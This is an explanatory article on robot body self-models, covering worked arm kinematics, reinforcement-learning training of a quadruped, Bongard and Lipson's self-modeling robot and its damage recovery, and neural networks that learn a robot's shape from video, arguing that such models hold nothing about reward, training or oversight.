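# Robot self-models of the body, and why they contain nothing about reward, training or oversight

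## What a body self-model is and how robots are trained

A body self-model is a learned model in a robot's software that predicts the robot's own shape, position or motion from its motor commands or joint angles. It is used mainly for planning. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that use one to compare the outcomes of possible movements without making them. A body self-model can also reveal damage, because a damaged body no longer matches the model's predictions. Engineers traditionally write the model of a robot's body by hand from design drawings, whereas a self-model is built partly or entirely from data on the robot's own movement.

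Many walking robots instead learn to walk through reinforcement learning. A program scores the robot's behaviour with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

Morphology is the shape and arrangement of a robot's parts, such as the number of legs and the length of each limb. Kinematics is the relation between joint angles and the positions of those parts, while dynamics covers masses and forces. Proprioception is the sensing of one's own body from inside. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) lists two main kinds of proprioceptive sensor: encoders, which measure joint angles, and inertial units, which measure the trunk's rotation and acceleration.

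### A two-link arm

Take an arm that moves in a flat plane, with its shoulder bolted down at the origin. The upper link has length l1 = 30 cm and the forearm has length l2 = 20 cm. The shoulder angle θ1 runs from the horizontal to the upper link, and the elbow angle θ2 runs from the line of the upper link to the forearm. The fingertip is then at

x = l1 cos θ1 + l2 cos(θ1 + θ2)

y = l1 sin θ1 + l2 sin(θ1 + θ2)

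With θ1 = 0° and θ2 = 90°, the upper link lies flat and the forearm points straight up. The equations give x = 30 + 0 = 30 cm and y = 0 + 20 = 20 cm.

Roboticists call this calculation forward kinematics. Hoffmann (2020), in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, distinguishes the lengths, which are the long-term body model, from the angles, which describe the body's current state and come from proprioception. Planning solves the same equations in reverse to find the angles that reach a target. The point (30, 20) has a second solution, with the shoulder at 67.4° and the elbow at −90°, and a planner can pick whichever solution clears an obstacle.

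Now suppose the forearm snaps and 15 cm of it remains. The joint sensors still read 0° and 90°, so the model still predicts a fingertip position of (30, 20), but a camera shows the fingertip at (30, 15). In this pose, changing the forearm length moves the fingertip only vertically and by the same amount, so the 5 cm error means l2 should be reduced from 20 to 15. This correction also applies to poses the arm has not tried since the break. For the arm stretched out flat, the model now predicts a reach of 45 cm instead of 50.

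One measurement does not prove that the forearm is short, though. If both joint sensors had slipped, so that the shoulder was at −9.6° and the elbow at 98.4°, an intact arm would put its fingertip at the same (30, 15). A second pose can distinguish the two explanations. When both sensors read zero, an arm with a short forearm puts its fingertip at (45, 0), while an intact arm with slipped sensors puts it at about (49.6, −5.4). Diagnosing damage takes several movements, and some movements are more informative than others.

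The number 15 also has a plain meaning. Hoffmann (2022) points out in *Body schema or the body as its own best model* that in traditional robot models, it is clear which parameter stands for which part of the body, and its value should be the true physical one. Neural networks are somewhat harder to interpret but can go through the same cycle. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) fitted a real arm with a bent link. Camera images stopped matching the network's predicted images, and retraining on new images reduced the mismatch.

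Working systems can keep the explicit form too. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, describe each joint by the position and direction of its axis in space and combine the motions along the arm. On a real six-axis arm, their learned model predicted the position of the arm's tip with a median error of 6.4 mm over 15 poses, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the nominal model. They also compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in their joint axes. One misplaced the tip by 34.19 mm on average and the other by 2.49 mm, but the images rendered from the two were of similar quality and did not reveal the larger error. Similarly, the two-link arm's joint sensors did not detect its 5 cm error, which was found only because a camera measured the fingertip.

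### One training run for a walking robot

In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a controller for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Their training run is fairly typical of the method.

The controller is a policy, a learned function that turns observations into motor commands. Its input is a list of 48 numbers:

- 12 joint positions, 12 joint speeds and the 12 commands of the previous step
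- three numbers each for the trunk's velocity, its rotation, the direction of gravity and the velocity that the user has requested

The policy outputs 12 target positions, one per joint. Three layers of 512, 256 and 128 artificial neurons connect the input to the output, which makes about 190,000 adjustable weights. The software scales the outputs down and adds them to a normal standing pose, so even an untrained policy makes only small movements around a stable stance.

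Training took place in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move under gravity, friction and contact. The simulator ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once on a single graphics card. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy issued its 12 commands, the simulator computed the resulting motion, and a reward function scored the result.

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz built that function from five rewards and 14 penalties, each with its own weight. One reward is 5 × exp(−error), where the error is the gap between requested and actual velocity. A robot told to walk at 1 m/s gets about 4.1 from this term if it walks at 0.8 m/s and about 1.8 if it stands still. Other terms include rewards for a regular gait and for lifting the feet, and penalties for slipping, jerky commands and scraping the calves along the ground.

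The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, then uses the scores to change the weights. It adds up the rewards that followed each action, discounting them by 1 percent per step, so that a reward one second away counts for about 61 percent of its value. From this total it subtracts the total expected from that situation, as estimated by a second network, the critic. The difference is the action's advantage, Â. Gurram, Uttam and Ohol (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, give the basic quantity to maximise as the average of log π(a|s) · Â, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s. Raising this average makes better-than-expected actions more probable and worse-than-expected ones less probable. Proximal policy optimization also limits how far one update can shift the policy. The run ended after 5,000 rounds, which took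 about three hours.

The reward changes the policy's weights during training but is never an input to the policy. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used *Isaac Lab* (2025), in which each simulation step returns observations, rewards and terminations (signals that an attempt has ended, for instance in a fall) as separate outputs. The policy computes its next command from the observations, while the rewards and terminations go to the training algorithm. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports a policy with nearly the same inputs as the Go1's, also without reward, after training on 1.97 billion simulated samples.

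The next step is sim-to-real transfer, which means running the policy on a physical robot. No simulator matches reality exactly, so Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied the simulation during training. They varied foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1 and the mass of the robot's parts from 0.8 to 1.3 times the normal value, and applied a random push to the trunk every 10 to 15 seconds. A policy that copes with all these variations has a fair chance of working on the real robot. The simulator also provides the trunk's exact velocity, which is called privileged information because the real robot has no sensor that measures it directly. On the Go1, a function called a state estimator inferred the velocity from sensor readings.

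Dowdy and Chagas Vaz exported the policy as a file and ran it on a small computer without further training. The robot walked over gravel, sand and slopes. When someone kicked it three times, harder each time, it stumbled but did not fall.

By then the weights no longer changed. A kick altered the robot's observations, and therefore its next commands, but not the function that mapped one to the other. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, describe this as the usual state of humanoid robots after deployment, when they are put into actual use: developers train a policy for a fixed objective and then freeze it. Their survey covers robots that instead keep learning from experience during use. Even for these robots, the proposed scheme separates a fast loop, in which the robot acts with everything fixed, from a slow loop lasting hours to months, in which updates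 must pass a safety check under human oversight.

### Where the people stand

Designers revise the reward as they see what behaviour it produces. In early attempts, the Go1 policy drove joints to their limits for a single time step, so Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added a penalty with a weight of −100, by far the largest in their list. Training under the new reward discourages that behaviour, but none of the policy's 48 inputs records that anyone objected to it. Tuning of this kind seems to be common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams that explained their reward design process in correspondence had used trial and error, though they worked on driving rather than walking.

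Someone also has to watch the run and decide whether to continue it. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) gave most of this work to an AI agent, Anthropic's language model Claude, while a human set the broad goals. Over more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, the agent read logs, edited reward terms, launched jobs and stopped runs that hung or made poor progress. The agent handled a great deal of information about training, but all of it concerned a separate network, the robot's walking policy, which had no part in these decisions.

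A robot in use also needs a way to stop, usually an emergency stop, especially since verifying the safety of legged robots' controllers is still an open problem, as Frey and colleagues note. Cutting the power would make a humanoid fall over, so in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use an emergency stop that starts a fallback controller, which brings the robot to a steady standing pose. They trained a separate network, called a monitor, to estimate the probability that the fallback controller would succeed from the robot's current state without a fall or a forbidden collision. The monitor can also trigger the stop when that probability drops too low.

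This monitor comes closer to a model of being stopped than any other component described so far, but it predicts only a physical outcome, which is whether the robot would stay upright once the stop begins. Its output doesn't include who might press the button or why.

### Four possible contents of a self-model

A self-model, in the broad sense, is a model inside a system that predicts something about that system. Self-models can differ in what they predict, and four possibilities matter for a trained robot.

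| Content | What the model represents | Where the information sits in the Go1 run |
|---|---|---|
| Body | The robot's shape, position or motion | Sensor readings in the policy's input |
| Reward | The score that behaviour earns or will earn | Reward function and critic |
| Training | That the system is or was in training, on what objective, and that its behaviour affects how it changes | Training algorithm and its settings; the researchers |
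| Oversight | People or software that observe the system and can correct, retrain or stop it | The researchers and their logs |

The discussion of situational awareness in language models also starts from a model's information about its training. The term further includes the ability to tell training from testing and use.

The table sorts models by what they represent, not by what shaped them. Reward shaped the Go1 policy's weights throughout training, but that alone does not mean the policy represents reward. A list of the policy's inputs is also not enough to determine whether it does. The Go1's observations include both the requested and the actual velocity, which are enough to calculate one of the 19 reward terms, so a network could in principle estimate that term internally.

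However, a robot can learn a model of its body separately from any reward. In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained self-models on data from random movement, known as motor babbling, to predict a simulated robot's next state. They then used those predictions to train policies for walking and jumping, supplying the reward for each task from outside the self-model. Switching tasks required a new reward and a new policy but no new data about the body.

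The two-link arm is the extreme case, because its equations describe only the body and have no terms for reward, training or oversight. The reason could be the model's small size or what it is trained to predict. If size is the obstacle, a much larger body model might come to include the rest. But size alone will not help if the prediction target is what matters. Only errors in the fingertip's position correct the arm's equations, and a model with a billion parameters, corrected the same way, would still be learning where the fingertip is. We can distinguish these explanations by studying large models that predict only the body and small models trained to predict something else.

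## How a four-legged robot inferred its own shape and recovered from damage

Working out a robot's layout is harder than correcting one wrong length in a known layout, as with the two-link arm. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, roboticists at Cornell University, presented a four-legged robot whose software started with no description of how its parts fitted together. The software moved the robot, recorded how its trunk tilted, and searched for a simulated body that would have tilted the same way. It then searched for a gait in that simulation. After the team removed the lower part of one leg, the same procedure inferred a shorter leg and produced a different gait.

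Bongard defended this approach by arguing that physical trials are risky. In Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured* (2006), he pointed out that a planetary rover cannot try hundreds of thousands of movements to recover from damage, since it might make the damage worse or fall off a cliff. A robot with a model of itself can run most of those trials in simulation.

### Fitting a body to tilt readings

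The robot had eight motorised joints, two per leg, with a sensor on each joint and two sensors for the tilt of the trunk. The joint sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles. All the evidence about the body's layout came from the trunk's left-right and forward-backward tilt, which gave 32 numbers over the 16 movements of a full run.

Each candidate self-model was a simulated robot in a physics simulator, with eight limbs joined in some arrangement. The software kept 15 candidates at a time. It gave each one the motor commands that the real robot had already carried out, and compared the tilts. Bongard, in *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (2009), describes the score as the average gap in degrees, which in simple notation is

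E(m) = (1/2n) Σ ( |Lᵢ − lᵢ(m)| + |Fᵢ − fᵢ(m)| )

Here n is the number of movements so far, and Lᵢ and Fᵢ are the robot's sideways and forward tilt after movement i. The lower-case letters are the tilts of model m after the same movement. If the robot tilts 12° left and 3° forward, and a model tilts 8° left and 5° forward, the model's error for that movement is (4 + 2)/2 = 3°.

A random search then reduces the error. In the 2009 version, the software copies a model, changes one number in the copy, such as where a limb attaches, and keeps the copy only if its error is lower. It does this 200 times for each of the 15 models before the robot moves again.

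In *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) added foot contacts and the height of the belly above the ground to the sensor data, and scored each model on the movement it predicted worst instead of on its average across movements. When they left out different sensors in turn, estimates of leg length were good only if the data included tilt.

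### Choosing the next movement

After a few movements, quite different bodies can fit the readings equally well, as a short forearm and slipped sensors did for the two-link arm. The robot's software had to find on its own a movement that would produce different readings for those different bodies.

It did so by running possible movements on all 15 candidates and picking the one on which their predictions differed most. A simple version of the disagreement score for a movement a adds two variances:

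D(a) = Var(l₁(a), …, l₁₅(a)) + Var(f₁(a), …, f₁₅(a))

If every model predicts a tilt to the left, D is small and the robot would learn little from the movement. If some predict left, some right and some no tilt, at least some of the models must be wrong, and the robot's actual tilt will show which. The robot performs the movement, the software adds the result to its data, and model fitting resumes. According to Scientific American, the researchers set the interval between movements to 20 minutes, so a run of 16 movements took about five hours.

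Bongard (2007), in *Action-selection and crossover strategies for self-modeling machines*, found that picking the movement on which the candidate models disagree most was not the best choice in a robot application, although theory supports it. His later paper illustrates the difficulty with a robot balancing on two of its upper legs. The real trunk may stay level while a nearly correct model tips over, which gives a good model a large error. Bongard therefore made a slightly altered copy of each model and penalised movements for which the copy and the original predicted very different tilts.

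### Where the task score enters

Up to this point the software has used no measure of walking. After the sixteenth movement, it uses the best model to search for motor commands, scoring each attempt by how far the simulated body moves forward. The robot then carries out the highest-scoring commands. In a 2006 report for *Science News*, Weiss describes distance travelled as the goal the designers specified.

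Bongard and Lipson (2014), in *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience*, look back on the system as three separate optimisers, each with its own score:

| What the search varies | What it is scored on | Uses distance travelled? |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated body | Match between predicted and measured tilt | No |
| The next test movement | Disagreement among the candidate bodies | No |
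| The gait | Forward movement of the best simulated body | Yes |

Recovery from damage follows the same order. The robot refits its body model when it gets unexpected sensor readings or a signal from outside. Once the model has a shorter leg, the old gait no longer works in simulation, so the robot searches for a new one. It still scores gaits by distance and never uses that score to correct the body model.

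The team used an explicit simulated body instead of a neural network for two reasons. First, people can check a simulated body by looking at it. Second, the gait search needed predictions of how far the robot would travel, and the robot's data contained tilts but no distances, so a network trained on them would predict only tilts. Once the simulated limbs were in the right places, the simulator could compute distance as well, but only because the designers had supplied the laws of motion. Later groups did use neural networks, including the camera-trained one that Hu and colleagues fitted to a bent arm.

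The procedure also applies to systems other than a robot's own body. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, had presented it as a general way to infer the structure of a hidden system from few experiments. Bongard lists gene networks and damage in truss structures among its other applications. In the 2009 work, the models ran on a desktop computer rather than on the robot, and a memory card carried commands and readings between the two. The method treats the robot no differently from a truss, and the result is a self-model because the robot that supplied the data later uses it.

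### How well it worked

The team compared the method with two simpler ones. One made all its movements at random, then fitted models to all the results together. The other alternated between moving and fitting, as the full method did, but chose its movements at random. The team ran each method 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it, with 16 physical movements per run. The methods used similar amounts of computation, about 250,000 to 300,000 simulations.

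| | Random movements, fitted together | Random movements, fitted in turn | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the correct layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The differences in average error are much stronger evidence than the counts in the top row. With 30 runs per method, chance alone would produce a gap in counts as large as 13 against 8 nearly one time in five. Before damage, the gap in average error between the full method and either alternative is more than six times its standard error. The two random methods did about equally well before damage, so the benefit came from choosing the movements, not from alternating between moving and fitting.

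After the damage, all three methods started from the best model of the intact robot. The remaining part of the leg was 9.7 cm long, so an error of 2.17 cm is still more than a fifth of its length. The error also varied less with the chosen movements, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm, compared with about 3 cm for the random methods.

Even with the full method, the robot inferred the wrong layout in 17 of 30 runs. Some models that fitted the tilt readings included limbs the robot didn't have. Lipson described this to Scientific American as a "phantom limb" syndrome, with the robot "thinking it had arms and legs where it didn't".

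The software cannot compare a model with the true body, but disagreement between models can also help it recognise a bad one. Across the 30 runs, the more a run's final models differed from one another, the further they tended to be from the truth, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.425. However, models that agree can share the same mistake. The team still used agreement to pick the most successful of the 30 runs, and used the best model from that run for the walking tests. A robot in the field would have had only one run, with a 43 percent chance of finding the right layout.

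The team ran the gait search 30 times inside the chosen model and tried all 30 gaits on the real robot. The distances it travelled did not closely match the predictions, probably in part because friction is hard to predict. But on the whole the gaits moved the robot forward, while 30 random sets of commands did not. The intact robot threw its body forward somewhat like an inchworm, as Scientific American describes, and the damaged one hobbled.

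### What the designers supplied

The 2006 search covered only flat arrangements of eight limbs (about 100,000 arrangements, according to Weiss), and the simulator supplied gravity, friction and contact. Bongard and Lipson's claim in their retrospective that "no assumptions were made about the structure of the robot" is therefore too strong.

According to Bongard, the algorithm in the closely related 2009 experiments started with the number of motorised parts, the mass and shape of each, the direction in which each motor turns, and the fact that parts join at right angles. The numbering of the parts also helped, because part 1 could attach only to the trunk, which was correct, and part 2 had a 50 percent chance of attaching to the right place before any learning.

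Even with such help, the problem was not easy. In the companion study of 2006, Bongard and colleagues' software had to find where each leg attached, how it was oriented, which way its joint turned and roughly how long it was. With nine random movements, the software got every attachment and orientation right in one run out of ten.

After the damage, the team allowed only the sizes of the limbs to change. This suited the injury, which had shortened a leg. The model could not have represented a dead motor, and could at best have imitated its effect with a wrong limb length. More data would not have helped, because the search could adjust only the quantities that the designers had put into the model, which were the positions and sizes of limbs.

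### Robots that exchange self-models

In a 2009 paper, Bongard tested two ways for robots with the same build to pool what they learn about their bodies. The robots can send all their readings to one shared model-fitting program, or each robot can fit its own models and regularly swap the best ones with the others.

Bongard used one physical robot to represent two or three. He recorded its tilt after each of 36 possible movements, then made a separate copy of the data for each imagined robot. To each copy he added a small constant tilt error, as if that robot stood on sloping ground or had a worn sensor. A self-model had 16 numbers for the body's layout, which all the robots shared, and two for the tilt error, which differed between robots.

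He compared 14 versions of the algorithm in 30 trials each, giving every version nearly the same amount of computation. Accuracy did not improve significantly when robots exchanged only their best model. It did improve when they exchanged several good models and the software could copy individual limbs from a worse model into a better one. A model that is poor overall may still have the left hind leg in the right place, because the robot that sent it happened to test that leg.

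With both additions, two or three robots produced more accurate models than a single robot from the twelfth round onward. Bongard also shows the best models after ten rounds from the first six trials each with one, two and three robots. The model had the correct layout in none of the six trials with one robot, four with two robots, and five with three.

A pair of robots makes two movements per round, so it should have some advantage over a single robot. However, the shared program received as many readings as the pair and did not do significantly better than one robot. Bongard's explanation is that a shared model has to account for several different tilt errors at once, which no single pair of numbers can do. When robots swap models, each can keep the layout and refit the two error numbers to its own sensors.

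Bongard describes the exchange as robots "communicating self-knowledge directly with one another". That self-knowledge consists of 18 numbers about limbs and tilt. As future work, he also proposes that a robot that has recovered from an injury could send others its new model and its new gait, so that a robot with a similar injury could look up the remedy. The gait would be a separate item in that message because the self-model doesn't record what the robot was trying to do.

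### The case against updating the model

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, argue that a damaged robot should not spend time building a new self-model. They object that doing so takes a lot of computation and may refine parts of the model that are irrelevant to the task. Even an accurate body model can produce gaits that fail in reality, where feet slip in ways the simulator does not reproduce. They add that about 15 movements are too few to identify a body reliably, and cite an earlier simulated experiment by Bongard and Lipson that needed 600 to 1,500.

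An alternative method keeps the model of the undamaged robot and learns where its predictions are wrong. The software searches for gaits in the old model, and every so often the real robot tries one for three seconds. By comparing the distance the model predicted with the distance the robot covered, the software learns to estimate how far it can trust the model's prediction for any other gait, based on which feet touch the ground and when. The search then favours gaits that are both fast in the model and trustworthy. If a leg is broken, gaits that depend on it get low trust scores, so the search moves towards gaits that don't, without the software ever identifying the broken part.

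Koos and colleagues tested this on a six-legged robot with 18 motors, alongside their own version of the 2006 method. Both methods used 25 tests on the robot. The table gives the distance, in centimetres, that the robot covered in three seconds. The last two columns are medians of five runs, calculated from the differences Koos and colleagues report.

| Condition | Standard gait, unchanged | Gait from an updated self-model | T-Resilience |
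|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 78 | 4 | 76 |
| One middle leg without power | 26 | 19 | 61 |
| One front leg shortened | 25 | −29 | 45 |
| One hind leg missing | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The gaits found with the updated self-model never outperformed the gait the robot already had, and when a leg was shortened, the new gait moved the robot backwards. Koos and colleagues attribute this to some models representing the body incorrectly and some gaits working only in simulation. T-Resilience took about 19 minutes per run, compared with 250 minutes for the self-model method.

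The comparison is not quite even. T-Resilience started from a correct, hand-built model of the intact robot, while the rival method had to start from random models in the undamaged case. The rival method's model had 30 adjustable quantities, including a switch for each motor, and tilt was measured with an on-board accelerometer, whereas Bongard's 2009 experiments used readings taken by hand to a tenth of a degree. T-Resilience's inventors also built the version of the rival method that lost, and each condition had only five runs.

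Nearly all of the 250 minutes went on computation. The self-model needed only 3.6 minutes of robot movement, less than the 6.3 minutes for T-Resilience, and simulators that run thousands of robots at once, like the one used to train the Go1, should cut the computing time considerably. Faster computing does not resolve the other objection, that a simulated floor does not behave like a real one. T-Resilience dealt with that problem by trying whole gaits on the robot and measuring how far it travelled, whereas the 2006 method measured only tilt and did not test a gait on the robot until the search was over.

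Koos and colleagues accept that an outdated self-model has limits. When the robot was missing a hind leg, about half of the trial gaits tipped it over and gave the software no useful information. For such cases, they suggest updating the self-model first and then running T-Resilience with the updated model. Later work on damage recovery instead used a map of expected performance, prepared before the robot was damaged.

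A self-model can stay useful when the robot's task changes, which partly answers the complaint that self-modelling spends effort on parts irrelevant to the task. The trust estimate in T-Resilience is a prediction about forward distance, so the robot would have to learn it again if its task changed to turning or climbing, while a corrected leg length in a self-model would still be correct.

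## Neural networks that learn a robot's body from movement and video

The 2006 robot adjusted the positions and sizes of limbs inside a simulator that already included gravity and contact. Since 2019, roboticists have instead trained neural networks on records of a robot's movement, mostly without a simulator or a list of parts. How useful these networks are depends largely on what they predict. Early ones predicted the position of an arm's tip, while later ones predict the surface of a whole body or the forces on it.

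### From the fingertip to the whole surface

In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson of Columbia University trained a neural network to predict the position of a four-jointed robot arm's tip from the arm's movements. The arm first moved at random along about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each, according to *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), an article for the university. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?*, Lipson compared this to moving one's muscles while watching a fingertip. After less than 35 hours of training, the predictions matched the real arm to within about 4 cm.

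Kwiatkowski and Lipson then had the arm pick up objects from known places on the ground and drop them into a container. The robot succeeded every time when it recalibrated its position between steps, and in 44 percent of attempts when it carried out the whole movement from the model's predictions alone. Errors of a few centimetres can add up unless they are corrected between steps.

A model of the tip leaves out the elbow, so a planner relying on it could bring the hand to its target while driving the elbow into a shelf. Chen and colleagues therefore modelled the arm's entire surface. Their network takes a point in space, X, and the arm's four joint angles, A, and returns the distance from that point to the nearest part of the arm:

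d(X, A) = F( C(X), K(A) )

C is a small network that processes the point, K is another that processes the joint angles, and F combines their outputs. The distance is zero on the surface and negative inside the arm. When the two-link arm has its upper link flat and its forearm pointing up, the point (15, 10) is 10 cm from the upper link, which is the nearest part. If the shoulder turns by 90°, the same point is 15 cm from the arm.

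Five depth cameras recorded the real arm while it moved at random. Each of the 7,888 real samples paired the joint angles with a cloud of points on the arm's surface and took about eight seconds to collect, or some 17 hours in all. The cameras measured where the surface was but not how far other points were from it. The loss, which is the error that training reduces, makes up for this by using general properties of distance. In simplified notation it is

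L = Σ_all | |∇d| − 1 | + Σ_surface ( |d| + 1 − ∇d · n ) + Σ_elsewhere exp(−α|d|)

Here ∇d is the direction and rate at which the predicted distance increases. Every term concerns the arm's geometry. The first sum requires the distance to change by 1 cm for every centimetre moved straight away from the arm. The second requires the distance to be zero at the measured surface points and to increase in the direction n that the surface faces. The third penalises distances near zero at points off the surface.

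Training took about a day on one graphics processor, and the finished network takes up 1.1 megabytes. A program can draw the whole arm in any pose in about 2.4 seconds by querying the network at many points, so people can compare the predicted body with the real one. In physical experiments, the model was accurate to about 1 percent of the workspace. It missed fine detail, which Chen and colleagues attributed to noisy depth readings and having only five viewpoints.

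### Learning from ordinary video

Hu and colleagues replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Their network also takes a point and the joint angles, but it returns a density, which indicates whether the arm occupies the point, and a visibility, which indicates whether the camera has a clear view of it. To predict one pixel of the image, the program queries 64 points along the line of sight through that pixel and adds up the products:

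pixel = Σ densityₖ × visibilityₖ

A point on the far side of the arm has density but no visibility, so it adds nothing to the predicted picture. The loss is the mean squared difference between that picture and the arm's real silhouette, at 100 by 100 pixels. The team used 10,000 images for training and validation and kept 2,000 for testing.

A single fixed camera would normally show the arm from only one side, but the first two joints turn the entire arm, which has the same effect on the image as moving the camera around it. Hu and colleagues wrote the rotations of those two joints into the program by hand and had the network learn only the other two, so their claim to need no prior knowledge of the arm's kinematics is somewhat too strong. They also painted the arm black and blue and filmed it against a plain background, which made the silhouettes easy to extract.

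Some early training runs got stuck predicting an empty picture, which has a low error because most pixels show background. The team restarted such runs and used only the central 50 by 50 pixels for the first 200 iterations. Two standard formulas for rendering images from a learned 3D scene produced only black pictures.

*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a robot that has 12 motors and carries a single first-person camera. A neural network predicts the robot's next state from five successive images and a proposed action, and training reduces the mean squared error of that prediction. The images contain information about the body because the view shifts as the robot moves. The network learns how the whole robot travels when its motors turn, whereas the two arm models predict only which space the arm fills.

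Another possible target is the effect of a small change in the commands. For the two-link arm in the pose above, turning the shoulder by 1° moves the fingertip 0.35 cm to the left and 0.52 cm up, while turning the elbow by 1° moves it 0.35 cm to the left. The table of such rates is called the Jacobian, J. Neural Jacobian Fields, a method published in *Nature* in 2025, learns a Jacobian for every point on a robot from video of random commands:

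δx = J(x) δu

δu is a small change in the commands and δx is the resulting motion of the point x. Projecting δx onto the camera image gives a predicted motion for each pixel, and training reduces the gap between this and the motion in the video. To control the robot, a program solves the equation for the δu that moves chosen points towards their targets. Joint angles never appear in the equation, so the method also suits soft robots, which may have no joints.

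### Finding the robot in a shared scene

In the fixed-camera setups described so far, the robot was the only moving body in view. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) filmed a humanoid with 29 joints next to a person, and simulated it next to an identical robot. Existing software extracted each body's silhouette, but no label indicated which silhouette belonged to the robot whose joint angles were recorded.

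The training signal came from timing. The robot's joint angles at a given moment match one of the silhouettes in that moment's image, and usually match none in an image from another moment. One network turns the joint angles and the robot's heading into a list of numbers, fᵢ, and another does the same for each silhouette. The program blends the two silhouettes' lists into a single list gᵢ for the image, giving far more weight to the one closer to fᵢ. For a batch of images, the loss is the average of

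−log [ exp(fᵢ · gᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ · gⱼ / τ) ]

The product f · g is large when two lists are similar, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from poor ones. The loss falls when the angles fit their own image better than they fit the other images in the batch. Choosing the person's silhouette doesn't lower the loss, because the person moves independently of the robot's joints.

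The trained system picked the right body in 99.7 percent of test images with a person and 99.5 percent with an identical robot. The second result is more convincing because a network could pass the first test by learning what robots look like. When the program gave both silhouettes equal weight, accuracy with a person fell to 75 percent. General image-and-text models did poorly when given the scene and the joint angles. GPT-5.5 scored 43 and 62 percent in the two tests, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An older open model, LLaVA, reached 77 percent with a person but 49 percent with a second robot, which suggests that it relied on appearance.

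The team then used the selected silhouettes to train a body model similar to the one by Hu and colleagues, with the robot's position and orientation as extra inputs. The overlap between predicted and true silhouettes scored 0.90 out of 1, as good as with perfect labels. This accuracy depended on the first stage selecting the right silhouettes. When the team swapped in the other body's silhouette in 10 percent of images, the score fell to 0.87 and faint patches of predicted body appeared where the other body had stood. The score fell to 0.11 when half the silhouettes were wrong.

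### Planning with a fixed model

During training, the program adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce a prediction error. To plan a movement, Chen and colleagues use gradient descent again, but they freeze the weights and adjust the joint angles. For example, to make the arm touch a ball 4 cm across, the program samples points on the ball's surface and uses the network to estimate how far each is from the arm in some pose. It then changes the joint angles step by step in whichever direction reduces the total distance. It starts from thousands of poses at once, because a search from a single pose can get stuck. Finding a solution took 2.9 seconds on average.

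To touch the ball specifically with its hand, the arm also needs a prediction of the hand's position. The team attached two new layers to K, the part of the network that processes joint angles, and trained only those layers. The test error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network of the same design trained from scratch. K had evidently learned something about how the joints move the hand while learning the whole shape.

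Avoiding an obstacle requires a path as well as a final pose. Chen and colleagues used a standard planner that grows a branching tree of poses and checks each one for collisions by querying the network at points on the obstacle. In simulation, with a 20 cm cube above the arm's base, the planner returned a path for 95 of 100 tasks, and 92 of those paths reached the target without a collision. The published check adds up the predicted distances over all sampled points and reports a collision if the total is small. If implemented as published, it could miss a light touch at one corner, because the distances at the other points would keep the total large. The team showed the same kinds of task on the real arm but gave success rates only for simulation.

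The humanoid used its model in much the same way, and the team tested this on the real robot. It had to switch on a small lamp by touch, which worked if the centre of its hand came within 100 mm of the lamp. It succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. When it had to reach the lamp through a hole of 100 mm radius in a board, it succeeded in 10 of 14.

In another test, the humanoid copied a person's whole-body poses, with an average error of 36 mm at the hands, feet and other tracked parts. The robot needed external support throughout. Its model predicts where the body will be at given joint angles but contains nothing about weight or balance, so it can't be used to rule out poses that would make the robot fall.

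A plan that is accurate inside a self-model can also miss the target when the robot carries it out. Chen and Tan compared two models of a simulated arm, one with joint axes fitted to images and the other with axes fitted to measured positions of the arm's tip. With both models, the planner found joint angles that put the predicted tip within about 0.03 mm of the target. When the arm carried out the commands, it missed by an average of 7.6 mm with the image-fitted model and 2.3 mm with the position-fitted one. On a simulated four-legged robot, the image-fitted model had the smaller predicted error, but the robot's feet missed by nearly ten times as much as with the other model.

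Chen and Tan find the better axes by moving one joint at a time. The tip then travels in a circle around that joint's axis, whatever lies between the joint and the tip, so a few measured positions are enough to locate the axis. The method needs an external way to measure the tip's position, such as a camera tracking a marker, and the designers also have to specify the order in which the joints connect.

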